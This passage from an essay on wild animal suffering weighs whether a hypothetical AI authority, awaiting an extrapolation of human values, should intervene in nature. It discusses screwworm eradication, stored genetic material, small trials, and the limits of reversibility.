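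The complaint about who decides is stronger. Humans would decide how long to wait while others suffer. A starving person can know that help is under discussion and may be among the people whose wishes decide the outcome. Neither is true of a calf with larvae in its navel. If the extrapolation takes five years because people need time to agree about justice among themselves, it is hard to explain why the calf should have to wait.

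Those who favour waiting can answer, without claiming that animals matter less, that nobody knows enough ecology to predict what a large intervention would do, even to suffering. Removing wolves would spare some deer a violent death, but the extra deer might strip the forest floor and change the lives of millions of insects for each deer saved. An AI authority could model this far better than ecologists can. But to judge whether the forest had improved, it would need to know what an insect feels and how much that matters. The value extrapolation is meant to answer the second question.

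People might also find on reflection that they value a nature nobody designed, including the parts that frighten them. If the AI had already turned wolves into grazing animals, people could read about wolves but not watch a pack hunt, so they would have lost some of the experience they needed to judge the question. A live base would then consist increasingly of people who had grown up with Pearce's wolves and thought them normal. But it seems wrong to make animals suffer so that people can form better opinions about that suffering. The worry justifies leaving some wild places alone for a time, but it gives no reason to withhold treatment from an injured animal that could be helped.

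### Trials and stored flies

A cautious AI authority could use measures that people can stop, try them in small areas first, and store the genetic material of any species that might go extinct. The screwworm suits this approach unusually well. Under the definition used by Kaebnick and colleagues, a species can be fully extinct while surviving in holding facilities, and factories can already rear screwworm larvae on artificial food, without a living host. The AI could keep several large colonies and freeze embryos from every region. If the verdict was that the fly had some value, people could release it again.

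Storage works less well for other animals. The Hastings Center essay explains that the "de-extinction" of a mammoth would mean modifying an Asian elephant to survive in the cold, and that producing even a few such animals is very difficult. They would have little genetic diversity and no herd to learn from. An AI authority might overcome the technical problems, but frozen cells do not preserve what a wolf learns from its pack. The authority should therefore treat the loss of a social mammal as permanent, even if it has stored the animal's cells.

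Small trials also have limits. A contraceptive trial on one island could show whether its deer become healthier and its plants recover, but not what would happen across a continent, where animals migrate and diseases arrive from elsewhere. An ordinary gene drive is poorly suited to a small trial because it may spread beyond the trial area. Researchers are working on drives that fade with time or affect only one population, and the AI could wait for those.

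Reversible relief also takes continual work. The screwworm's return shows this, since decades of success depended on maintaining a barrier. Kaebnick and colleagues take the resurgence as a sign that only complete eradication may last. But the main obstacle to clearing South America with sterile flies has been the cost, which would matter little to an AI authority. It could release sterile males across the continent and keep searching for survivors, so it would not need a gene drive. South American governments, starting with Uruguay, have already shown interest in eradication.

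Such a programme would spare many animals a terrible death, and few people would regret losing the fly. But it would prevent only a small part of the suffering in nature, and the same caution would rule out most attempts to reduce the rest. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Why Wild Animals?* argues for research because so much about helping wild animals is uncertain. An AI authority could use the wait to study what fish and insects feel, which would harm few animals if it mostly observed them. Learning that fish suffer badly might change people's values, but an extrapolation is supposed to include what people would want if they knew such things. Until the extrapolation finishes, the authority would have to leave mites and springtails alone, because nobody would know whether the world would be better with more or fewer of them.
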